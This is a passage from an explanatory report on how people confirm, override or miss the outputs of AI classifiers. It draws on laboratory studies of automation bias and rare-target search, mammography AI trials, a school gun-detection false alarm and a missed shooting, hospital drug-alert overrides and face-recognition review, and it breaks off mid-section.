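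The researchers report performance as d′ (d-prime), a measure of how well someone tells faulty products from good ones. The table converts the average d′ scores into approximate percentages of correct decisions, assuming that a student was as likely to call a good product faulty as to call a faulty one good.

| | With the 90% aid | With the 70% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Student working alone | 81% | 81% |
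| Student with the aid, no feedback | 84% | 79% |
| Student with the aid and feedback | 89% | 79% |
| Better of the student and the aid | 90% | 81% |

Students could have gained about nine percentage points by always following the better aid. They gained about three without feedback, which was not distinguishable from no gain, and about eight with it. Feedback raised both compliance and reliance, and with the better aid, reliance roughly doubled.

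Students performed slightly worse with the weaker aid than alone, whether or not they received feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer argue that the students should have ignored it. In principle, even a weak second opinion can help if it makes mistakes on different cases than the person does, but these students did not benefit from it. Their mistake resembles a mild form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated answer with too little checking.

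The experiment also tested the popular theory that people use an aid when they trust it more than themselves. On a five-point scale, students rated their trust in the better aid at 3.35 and their confidence in their own decisions at 3.48. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the aid was clearly more accurate. Students trusted the weaker aid much less than themselves but still used it. Their self-confidence did not predict how they used either aid.

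Students who trusted their aid more after training relied on it more later, with a modest correlation of 0.31, but they did not comply with it more. That figure combines both aids, so it may partly reflect that students with the better aid had good reason both to trust it and to rely on it. Feedback changed what students did but not how much they said they trusted the aid, although the paper's abstract says that it increased trust.

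Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, and so feel they should both contribute to the decision themselves and take some of the aid's advice. This would explain why people override a good aid too often and follow a bad one, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and did not measure it.

### When the error happens and how bad it is

The experiments so far treat all false alarms as equal. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether a single false alarm lowers trust more if it is severe or comes late. They asked 364 people to play either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each person saw an image classifier label 14 images. The classifier made either no mistakes or one, which came at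 the beginning, at the end or at a random point. A separate group had already judged which mistakes were severe. After the last image, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe false alarm came at the end, compared with 3.35 when the final false alarm was mild. In the military setting, trust was about 0.85 points lower among participants who saw a severe final error than among comparable participants who saw no error. In the social media setting, this difference was not significant.

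Without the error-free groups, the effects of severity and timing were still significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.043 and p = 0.047). The evidence that a late error does extra damage when it is severe was weaker (p = 0.08).

Freel and colleagues conclude that trust can recover from an early error if the classifier then performs well. Some participants described such a recovery in their written answers. One saw a mistake on the first image and thought the tool was bad, but ended up impressed. Others in the military setting stayed wary after a severe first error, however many correct labels followed. But participants rated their trust only once, so the ratings can't show whether anyone's trust fell and then rose. On average, people who saw an early error finished with slightly more trust (3.11) than people who saw a late one (3.01).

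If a classifier's quality is constant, one error in 14 is the same evidence about that quality wherever the error occurs in the sequence. A guard who trusts a weapon detector less at the end of a shift because the last alert was false is giving that alert too much weight, unless something has changed, such as the light. A severe mistake, however, can justify more caution about flags even if the classifier is no less accurate than before, because it may reveal a serious weakness and makes acting on a false flag more harmful.

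The study tested only false alarms, partly because people in its preliminary test had responded differently to false alarms and misses.

### Learning only from flags

In most of these experiments, people could learn about both false alarms and misses, but a moderator who reviews only flagged messages can learn only about false alarms. Psychologists call this selective feedback, which means that an earlier decision determines whether a person learns the outcome. Here, that decision is the classifier's choice of whether to flag a message.

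If the moderator in the messaging example knows how many messages the service handles, she can estimate the false-alarm rate from the flags she reviews. Almost all messages are harmless, so 9,990 false alarms in 1,000,000 messages is a rate of about 1%. She can't learn anything about the miss rate from the flags.

Someone who sees only the flagged messages may still form an opinion about the messages that pass. If false alarms make her doubt the whole system, as they seem to have done in the laboratory, she will expect many misses. That is a fair guess if the classifier is poor at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. But the false alarms may come from a low threshold for flagging, which would mean fewer misses. The flags alone don't show which explanation is right. She might instead take each day without a reported problem as proof that the passed messages are harmless, since nothing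 contradicts it.

In the laboratory, people who doubted an aid when it raised no alarm could check the gauge themselves. The moderator can't read a million messages, so her doubts are more likely to change how she treats flags or lead her to ask for fewer of them. Suppose the operator agrees and raises the threshold, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.25% and recall from 80% to 50%.

| | Old threshold | Higher threshold |
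|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 9,990 | about 2,500 |
| Correct flags | 800 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Misses | 200 | 500 |

This looks like a clear improvement to the moderators. They have less than a third of the work, and a flag is more than twice as likely to be right. They could notice that they now find 500 harmful messages instead of 800, but that could also mean that users are behaving better. The 300 extra misses don't appear in their queue. Their trust in the classifier would probably rise even though the messages it passes are now more likely to be harmful.

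The evidence for this account is indirect. Dixon and colleagues, Wiczorek and colleagues, and Song and Wolfe all gave people feedback on cases with and without a warning. Moderators usually get feedback only on flagged cases, and none of these studies tested that situation. The results show that false alarms can lower reliance even when people have good evidence about misses, but they don't show what happens when people have no such evidence.

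The closest comparison is the group in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment that used the better aid without feedback in the test trials. These students relied on its green cues about half as much as students who got feedback, so the lack of feedback made them more cautious rather than complacent. But they had already practised with full feedback, and they had to look at and judge every picture, whereas a moderator never sees the messages that the classifier passes.

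## Why do people fail to catch what the classifier missed?

Moderators who see only flagged messages can't catch the classifier's misses. In other jobs, a person looks at every case. A radiologist reads each mammogram alongside the software's marks, a baggage screener sees every bag, and a developer may have to approve each command an AI agent tries to run. These people could catch the cases the classifier misses, but in experiments they often catch fewer of them with the classifier's help than without it.

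Suppose the software puts no mark on a mammogram that shows a small cancer. The radiologist may notice a faint shadow but decide that it is harmless because the software didn't mark it. This is *automation bias*, which means following the software over other evidence. Or she may never see the shadow because she only glances at the image, since the software is usually right and she has a lot of other work. This is *complacency*. She may also stop looking early, and want strong evidence before she reports anything, because hardly any mammograms show cancer. This is the *low-prevalence effect* (prevalence means the base rate), and it would happen even without the software.

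### How experiments tell the causes apart

To test for automation bias, researchers compare people's judgments of the same cases with and without the classifier's output, some of which is deliberately wrong. To study the low-prevalence effect, they change only how often the target appears, so they don't need a classifier.

Complacency is harder to identify. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as checking an automated system less often than the situation requires and making errors as a result. Some researchers have inferred complacency from the errors alone, which is circular. Someone who rarely checks a very reliable system may be using their time sensibly and still miss its one failure.

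A better test is to record where people look. In the eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review, people who missed a system's failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what the system was doing. Complacency was greatest when the system was highly and constantly reliable and people also had another task to do by hand. Without the other task, the system's reliability made no difference. Two teams moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, but this did not eliminate the problem, which suggests that people's attention was on the other task even when the display was in front of them.

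Eye-tracking also helps separate cancers that radiologists never look at from those they look at and dismiss. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017), more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are ones they never look near. They may miss these because they are complacent or stop searching early. When they do look at a cancer but still miss it, the error is more likely to be one of judgment, which automation bias or a demand for stronger evidence can distort.

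### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe and colleagues ran the founding laboratory experiment on rare targets in 2005. People searched images for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that the searchers missed 7% of the targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%.

Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that when targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and need more evidence before they say a target is there. Eye-tracking supports the first idea, since people make fewer eye movements when targets are rare and more often fail to look at the target at all. Statistical analyses that separate people's caution from their ability to see the target support the second. Some misses happen only because people have got used to pressing the "absent" key, but the effect remains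 when they can correct these slips.

Wanting more evidence for a rare target can be reasonable, because a low base rate makes any sign of a target more likely to be a false alarm. But it is harmful when screeners are looking for cancers or weapons, because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that they should act on weaker evidence.

The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was mixing in short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

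Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people at 10% and 50% target prevalence and attributed most misses to mind wandering. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes the idea that people miss targets in moving displays because they stop searching too early. This matters for guards who watch live video.

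A classifier makes harmful cases even rarer among the ones it passes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports that screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose that 4 of 1,000 mammograms show cancer, and that software marks 100 of the 1,000, including 90% of those with cancer. On average, about 1 in 28 marked mammograms would show cancer, but only 1 in 2,250 unmarked ones would. A radiologist who can see the marks is therefore doing two different searches, and cancer in the unmarked mammograms is more than 20 times as rare as the target was in the hardest condition of the 2005 experiment.

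### Pooling the judgments of several people

People also label the data that many classifiers learn from, so a classifier can learn to repeat their misses. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether each image of a white blood cell showed a blast, which in this task meant a cancerous cell.

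Participants got no feedback on two-thirds of the images, and 20% of those were blasts in every condition. The other third were test images. Participants learned the correct answer after judging each one, and their judgments of these images decided their place on the leaderboard. The researchers varied how many test images were blasts (20% or 50%) and whether participants answered yes or no or gave a probability.

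When 20% of the test images were blasts, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the blasts among the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the normal cells. When half were blasts, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The images that needed labels were equally difficult in both conditions, so the feedback mainly changed how ready people were to say "blast".

The researchers then pooled nine judgments for each image. When people gave yes-or-no answers and blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the pooled labels still missed 28% of the blasts. If nine people each missed 37.5% of the blasts independently, their majority vote would miss about 22%. The pooled labels did worse, as one would expect if people tend to miss the same cells.

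Probabilities worked better, because the researchers could correct them. They used the test images to fit this formula, in which p is the stated probability and q the corrected one:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The left side is the logarithm of the corrected odds. A positive β raises all the odds, and α stretches or compresses the differences between them. Correcting each person's answers separately made the results worse, with about 60% of blasts missed. Averaging nine of these corrected answers and applying the formula again to the averages cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

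The second correction worked because the pooled answers were consistently too low. In one example, about 75% of the images with a pooled probability between 29% and 43% were blasts. Raising a typical answer in that group from 36% to 75% multiplies the odds by about 5.

Pooling judgements can also make misses more common. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier laboratory study in which students judged the same kind of cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. This happens because a majority vote makes the more likely answer even more likely. If seven people each independently have a 60% chance of missing a blast, the majority will miss it 71% of the time, compared with 29% if each has a 40% chance.

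Classifiers trained on the labels from the field experiment showed much the same pattern. Those trained on pooled yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, only slightly fewer than the labels did. An operator could use the same correction elsewhere only if they had enough cases whose true status is known. The experiment covered a single task, and its target appeared in one image out of five, which is not very rare.

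### When the computer marks the wrong place

Kunar tested how people search when software marks suspicious areas. In each of two experiments, 20 people with no training in reading mammograms learned to recognise a few cancers and then searched 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions. Kunar had pasted a cancer into 100 of each 1,000. Of these 100, 60 had a red box marking the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box.

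The experiments compared three ways to show the boxes:

- In the automatic condition, the box appeared together with the mammogram.
- In the interactive condition, people first gave an answer without the box and could then choose whether to check it.
- In the confirm condition, people first gave an answer without the box, always saw the software's result next and then answered again.

| | Cancers missed in the automatic condition | Cancers missed in the other condition |
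|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 26% | 32% (interactive) |
| Experiment 2 | 29% | 21% (confirm) |

People in the interactive condition chose to check the software on only 34% of trials, but they raised fewer false alarms than people in the automatic condition (17% against 30%). In the second experiment, false alarms did not differ significantly between the conditions.

People missed 32% of cancers in the interactive condition of the first experiment and 21% in the confirm condition of the second. Kunar had urged people in the second experiment to take their time, after many in the first had answered implausibly fast. But better searching in general probably doesn't explain the lower miss rate, because people missed slightly more cancers in the automatic condition of the second experiment than in that of the first.

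The confirm condition's advantage over the automatic one came from mammograms with a box in the wrong place. When there was no box, the two conditions did not differ significantly, so looking first without the software did not clearly help people find the cancers it had missed. When the box was right, people missed more cancers in the confirm condition than in the automatic one (11% against 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

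Even the advantage with misplaced boxes may be partly due to how answers were scored. People spent about half a second on the second look, less than half as long as on the first, so they probably weren't searching again. Kunar suggests they took the box as a sign that they had overlooked something. They only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so someone who believed the wrong box got credit for finding the cancer.

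A misplaced box makes a cancer elsewhere harder to find because it draws the eye. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, explain this with a theory that people search the most eye-catching place first, then the next most eye-catching, until they find the target or give up. People therefore look at the box first and may stop there if they accept it, while those who dismiss it have to keep searching for a cancer that may stand out much less. Radiologists call it *satisfaction of search* when one finding ends the search for others. According to Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, sonar operators who look for threats on the seabed face the same risk and may also assume that the software has marked every threat.

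That assumption can do harm even when the software draws no boxes. Kunar and Watson report that in earlier experiments, when the software failed to mark a cancer, people using it missed that cancer more often than people who had never had the software. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes with text beside the mammogram, such as "Cancer Present". People still missed more cancers when the software was wrong, so attention-grabbing marks can't be the whole explanation. People missed fewer cancers when the software gave a definite warning about suspected cancers and otherwise showed nothing than when it also labelled the remaining mammograms "Cancer Absent". They seem to search less after an explicit all-clear than when the software shows nothing.

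Kunar and Watson also tried warning people that the software could make them miss cancers. The people were searching mammograms for masses, which could be cancerous or benign. A mild warning had no effect. A strong warning reduced both false alarms and the misses caused by misplaced boxes when half of the mammograms contained a mass, but only false alarms when 10% did. Telling people to distrust the software may not be enough when the target is rare, since they have a separate reason to stop searching early.

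### Radiologists with wrong advice

Trained radiologists are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

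| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's advice was wrong. Not every wrong rating was a missed cancer, because some of the wrong advice rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. The table compares mammograms with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any.

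In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared the same readers' performance with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Remembering the images from the first round should have helped them, so it can't explain the drop.

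Rarity can't explain it either. Forty of the 60 mammograms showed cancer, so the readers had no reason to think cancer was rare. Complacency may have played a part, because the readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often when the AI had missed a cancer, at 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain most of the lost sensitivity, although an average rate doesn't show whether a reader looked at the cancer itself. Automation bias is the most likely main cause.

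The AI's false alarms did not have the same effect. On healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the AI, up from 21% without it. In one case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the AI, even though it had put three marks on the images. All three marks had low scores, which may have reassured the readers.

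Experience may protect people better against wrong flags than against wrong passes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged brain scans with and without an AI's false marks for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the false marks and 23.3% with them, while very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way. An expert can examine a marked spot and see that it is harmless, but to correct a wrong pass she has to search the whole image because nothing is marked.

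A pass from a classifier can also make people more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was trusting the AI more than their first judgment.

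AI can still improve radiologists' accuracy overall, as it did in a 2025 eye-tracking study (RSNA, 2025). The radiologists in that study spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This shift helps when the AI has flagged the right area but hurts when the cancer is somewhere else. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), a radiologist's opinion column, discusses the fall from 71% to 39% alongside a study published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists in the share of cancers they found.

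Both results can be true of the same system. Suppose the AI flags 90 of 100 cancers. A radiologist who finds 71% of cancers when working alone would miss 29. With the AI, suppose she finds 95% of the flagged cancers and 39% of the others. She would miss about 11 in total, including about 6 of the 10 that the AI did not flag. Working alone, she would have missed about 3 of those 10.

### Would the same happen in practice?

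Laboratory studies differ from practice in ways that could make these effects look too large or too small. One difference is how often the software is wrong. The ratings in Dratsch and colleagues' study were wrong for 30% of the 40 mammograms that followed the training set. The AI in Taib and colleagues' study was wrong on 28 of 60 cases because the researchers had deliberately picked difficult ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that Dratsch and colleagues' figures can't be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

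Real systems make fewer errors than those in experiments, so people miss fewer errors in total. People may still be worse at catching each one, because they watch a system less closely when it has almost always been right. Studies of complacency suggest this, but people in an experiment may also defer to a system simply because a researcher gave it to them.

High stakes don't remove the low-prevalence effect in professionals, even though a radiologist has more reason to be careful than a student, who harms nobody by missing a pasted-in cancer. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a larger reward, but that prevalence affected their searching more than reward did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that the effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners.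 In one clinical study that Kunar describes, researchers slipped mammograms with known cancers into the normal workload, and trained readers missed the cancers 30% of the time.

The clearest reason laboratory results are too optimistic is that cancers are much more common in the experiments than in real screening. They appeared in 10% of Kunar's mammograms and two-thirds of Taib and colleagues', compared with 0.3% to 0.4% in real screening. Cancers stay rare even when software sorts the cases and people read only the rest. Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if software took half of the cases off radiologists' lists, the prevalence among the others would only double, from 0.4% to 0.8%. The laboratory results are therefore good evidence that people overlook a classifier's misses, but not of how many they overlook. Measuring that requires screening trials that count later cancers,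 or tests that plant threat images among real bags.

A better classifier misses fewer harmful cases, but a human reviewer is less likely to catch each one it does miss. Harmful cases become rarer among the cases it passes, and its long record of correct passes gives the reviewer good reason to look less closely and to doubt her own judgment when something does look harmful.

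## How are flags confirmed or overridden in practice?

A flag often reaches several people before anyone acts on it. Whether a false flag does harm depends on who sees it, what evidence they have, who is allowed to cancel it, and whether the cancellation reaches the people who would act. Omnilert sells gun-detection software to schools. In Maryland, armed police responded to one of its false alarms after reviewers had already cancelled it. In Tennessee, the software raised no alarm before a fatal shooting, so the reviewers had nothing to check.

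### A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's school district introduced Omnilert in 2023, software that searches footage from the district's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the official procedure. Trained staff in the district's safety department review each alert. They either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it, which ends the process. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

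On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a student who was waiting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The district's timeline shows what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
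| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Police made Allen and three friends kneel at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the lawsuit the four later filed. The police found no gun.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the police came even though the reviewers had already cancelled the alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal got it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

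The Inspector General found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The district could cancel an alert in Omnilert, but doing so did not stop a police response that had begun with a phone call.

One of the students' lawyers says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that the principal overrode the cancellation. She would have had to know about the cancellation to override it, and school officials say that she did not. The district needs a clear rule about who has the final say if she knew and disagreed, or a cancellation that nobody can overlook if she didn't know.

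The complaint also alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that Omnilert's own monitoring team approved the image before forwarding it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. The district had set the system to notify administrators and police at that point, before the district's safety staff had reviewed the alert. No court has ruled on these allegations.

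If the system had held the alert until the district's staff decided, the principal would have received nothing. But holding alerts would delay real ones by a minute or two, and if the staff wrongly cancelled a real alert, nobody else would be able to object. Sending the alert to everyone at once avoids both problems, though it works only if the cancellation is as hard to miss as the alert.

The base rate and the harm from each kind of error help explain the principal's call. The Inspector General reported that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. Suppose that 1 alert in 100 shows a real threat, and that ignoring a real threat is 99 times as bad as responding to a false one. For someone who knew only about the alert, responding and not responding would be equally good choices. Now suppose that trained reviewers cancel 98% of false alerts and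 2% of real ones. The chance of a real threat after a cancellation is then about 1 in 4,850, which is too low to justify a response. The principal acted on the alert alone, although the cancellation was available.

If the 90% rating was meant as the probability of a threat, it is hard to reconcile with the record. Both figures could still be correct, because the 1% covers alerts with every rating, and some alerts may show real guns that pose no threat, such as police officers' guns.

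The responding officers could also have checked the photograph themselves. A lawyer for the students told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that all the officers had photographs of one of the boys holding the bag. The complaint alleges that they did not review the picture before drawing their guns. Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert also received notice of the cancellation. If so, ten people in the police department had that notice before their colleagues set out.

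The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but had no attendance logs to prove it. It accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police that November.

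Investigators found no racial bias in the software and said it had reacted to the position and movement of Allen's hand. Omnilert instead blamed problems with the image, including how the bag was lit. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part and questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no one can determine from a finding about the software.

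After the incident, both the superintendent and Omnilert said the system had worked as intended, because it had detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. Omnilert later told WMAR-2 News that it sends reviewers anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Such a low threshold is reasonable only if cancellations hold, so that a false alarm takes two minutes of a reviewer's time and can't bring armed police to a school.

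### A shooting with no alert to review

On 22 January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alert, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a classmate and wounded another before killing himself. The district had installed Omnilert in all its schools in February 2024, ABC 17 News reports, but the system did not detect his pistol.

District officials and Omnilert explain the failure differently. A district spokesman told reporters that the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun was not visible. After a survivor sued, the company told WPLN News that its software had not malfunctioned and "simply was not present" in the area because of the district's decision about which cameras to use it on (*He survived the Antioch High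 shooting*).

Closer cameras might have caught the gun if it was in view but too far away, but more cameras would not have given an earlier warning if it was hidden until he fired. The software may never have received a usable image, so the company can be right that it did not malfunction even though the gun was missed. Parents and staff want to know how often someone can bring a gun into the school without setting off an alert, and that depends on the cameras as well as the classifier.

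None of the checks at Kenwood could have helped at Antioch, even with a larger review team or a better app, because each begins with an alert. People learned of the miss only because the student fired the pistol. If he had taken it home unused, the district would probably have concluded that the system worked that day.

### Drug warnings in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is too high. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a list. Because the same doctor judges the warning and acts on it, the decision can't get lost between people, as one did at Kenwood. But doctors may dismiss warnings too readily.

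Clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they get when entering orders by computer. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

How often overrides are appropriate varies widely by type of warning. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) examined three years of warnings at a large teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode about 73% of the warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the types studied, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share was 98% for warnings about duplicate drugs and only about 2% for warnings that suggested a different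 drug because of a patient's poor kidney function. Switching off half the warnings at random because of the average would therefore remove some of the ones the hospital most needs.

A high override rate does not show whether the warnings or the clinicians are at fault. If two hospitals each produce 1,000 warnings and clinicians at each override 900, the warnings could be at fault at one hospital and the clinicians at the other.

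| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that clinicians should follow | 60 | 400 |
| Of these, warnings that clinicians override | 10 | 310 |
| Warnings that clinicians rightly override | 890 | 590 |
| Share of overrides that are appropriate | 99% | 66% |

At Hospital A, 94% of the warnings are not worth following, and clinicians are good at picking out the rest, so the remedy is to send fewer useless warnings. At Hospital B, clinicians ignore more than three-quarters of the warnings they should follow. The software may be partly the cause even there, because most of its warnings are wrong and clinicians may have learned to click through them.

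Someone has to review the overridden warnings case by case to tell the two hospitals apart. That takes judgement, because a warning can be accurate and still not call for a change. Two drugs may interact, for example, but the patient may have taken both for years under regular blood tests. Reviewers also work from records, which may leave out what the doctor knew. Even a careful review of overrides can't show how many dangerous orders produced no warning.

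### Confirming a face-recognition match

Face-recognition software compares two photographs, gives them a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. When police search for a suspect, a match is a flag and a false match is a false alarm. The usual safeguard is to have a person compare the two faces.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well that works. They gave each of 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of photographs chosen with one of four commercial algorithms. Nine pairs showed different people whom the algorithm would match at one or more of the tested settings, and three showed the same person. The volunteers rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person, without seeing the algorithm's score or decision.

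The researchers grouped the false matches by the strictest software setting they would get past. Stricter settings have a lower *false match rate*, the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly calls a match. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that got past only the looser settings and 21% of those that got past the strictest.

Stricter settings leave fewer errors because they remove the easy ones. The table applies the volunteers' results to 10 million comparisons between different people.

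| False matches that appear at a false match rate of | Number | Share that reviewers accept | Number that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 8.5% | 765 |
| 1 in 100,000 but not 1 in 1,000,000 | 90 | 21% | 19 |

An operator gets both groups with a loose setting but only the second with a strict one. The strict operator's reviewers will catch a smaller share of the false matches they see, but far fewer innocent people will be wrongly matched by both the software and the reviewer. The paper's figures show that at the strictest setting, the reviewers' detection rate fell from about 91% to 79%, and the share of false matches they wrongly accepted more than doubled. The paper's discussion incorrectly says that the detection rate fell by more than half.

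The volunteers also rejected or were unsure about a third of the true matches, so a reviewer's agreement is fairly weak evidence that a match is correct. If half of the matches at the strictest setting were correct, 76% of the matches a reviewer accepted would be correct, as would 29% of those the reviewer did not accept.

Real reviewers could do better or worse than the volunteers. Edakoth and colleagues picked the most similar pairs in each group, which made the task harder, and they expect trained examiners to catch more. But all the photographs were sharp, front-facing portraits, and reviewers on the job often know that the software has declared a match. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may also have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different".

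The volunteers' error rate also depended on the software. For the hardest pairs, it varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. A buyer who plans to rely on human review should therefore ask how often people catch a product's mistakes, as well as how many it makes.

Salon reports that face-recognition software wrongly linked Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Police arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after four grandchildren, and she spent five months in jail before her release on 24 December 2025. The article does not describe how the police checked the match. A second look at the photographs might not have helped, because the software had already found the two faces alike. Evidence of where she was at the time of the fraud would have been a much better test.

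### What makes a check independent

A person who approves a flag may only be repeating the classifier's judgement. A human check adds most when the checker uses evidence the classifier didn't have, records a judgement before seeing the classifier's output, and has the power to stop the action that would follow.

New evidence matters because some mistakes come from the input. If a crumpled bag looks like a gun to the classifier in one frame, it may also look like a gun to a person. Omnilert's monitoring team reportedly approved the Kenwood image, and the company maintained that the object closely resembled a gun. The district's staff recognised the bag, so a second look at the same image can catch a mistake. But a call to a coach at the scene, or a view from another camera, could have identified the object even if the image had been more convincing.

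Baltimore's city schools, a separate district, use another company's scanners at the door. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, students make about 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30% of them (about 4,200) set off an alert, nearly always because of something like a laptop or a drink container. A guard who opens the bag can see what is in it without having to interpret the scanner's signal, so the check is nearly conclusive for that bag. It provides no information about the other entries, roughly 9,800 each morning.

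Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the classifier's output guards against the kind of automation bias that Taib and colleagues found in mammogram readers. The record shows what the reviewer thought without help, and makes it easier for the reviewer to keep that view if the classifier disagrees.

In an example from outside safety, *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts rated 12 teaching videos for ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing, on a five-point scale. In a second round, the experts saw an AI system's score and reasons for each rating. They said how far they agreed and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points and used 26 of these planted errors in the analysis.

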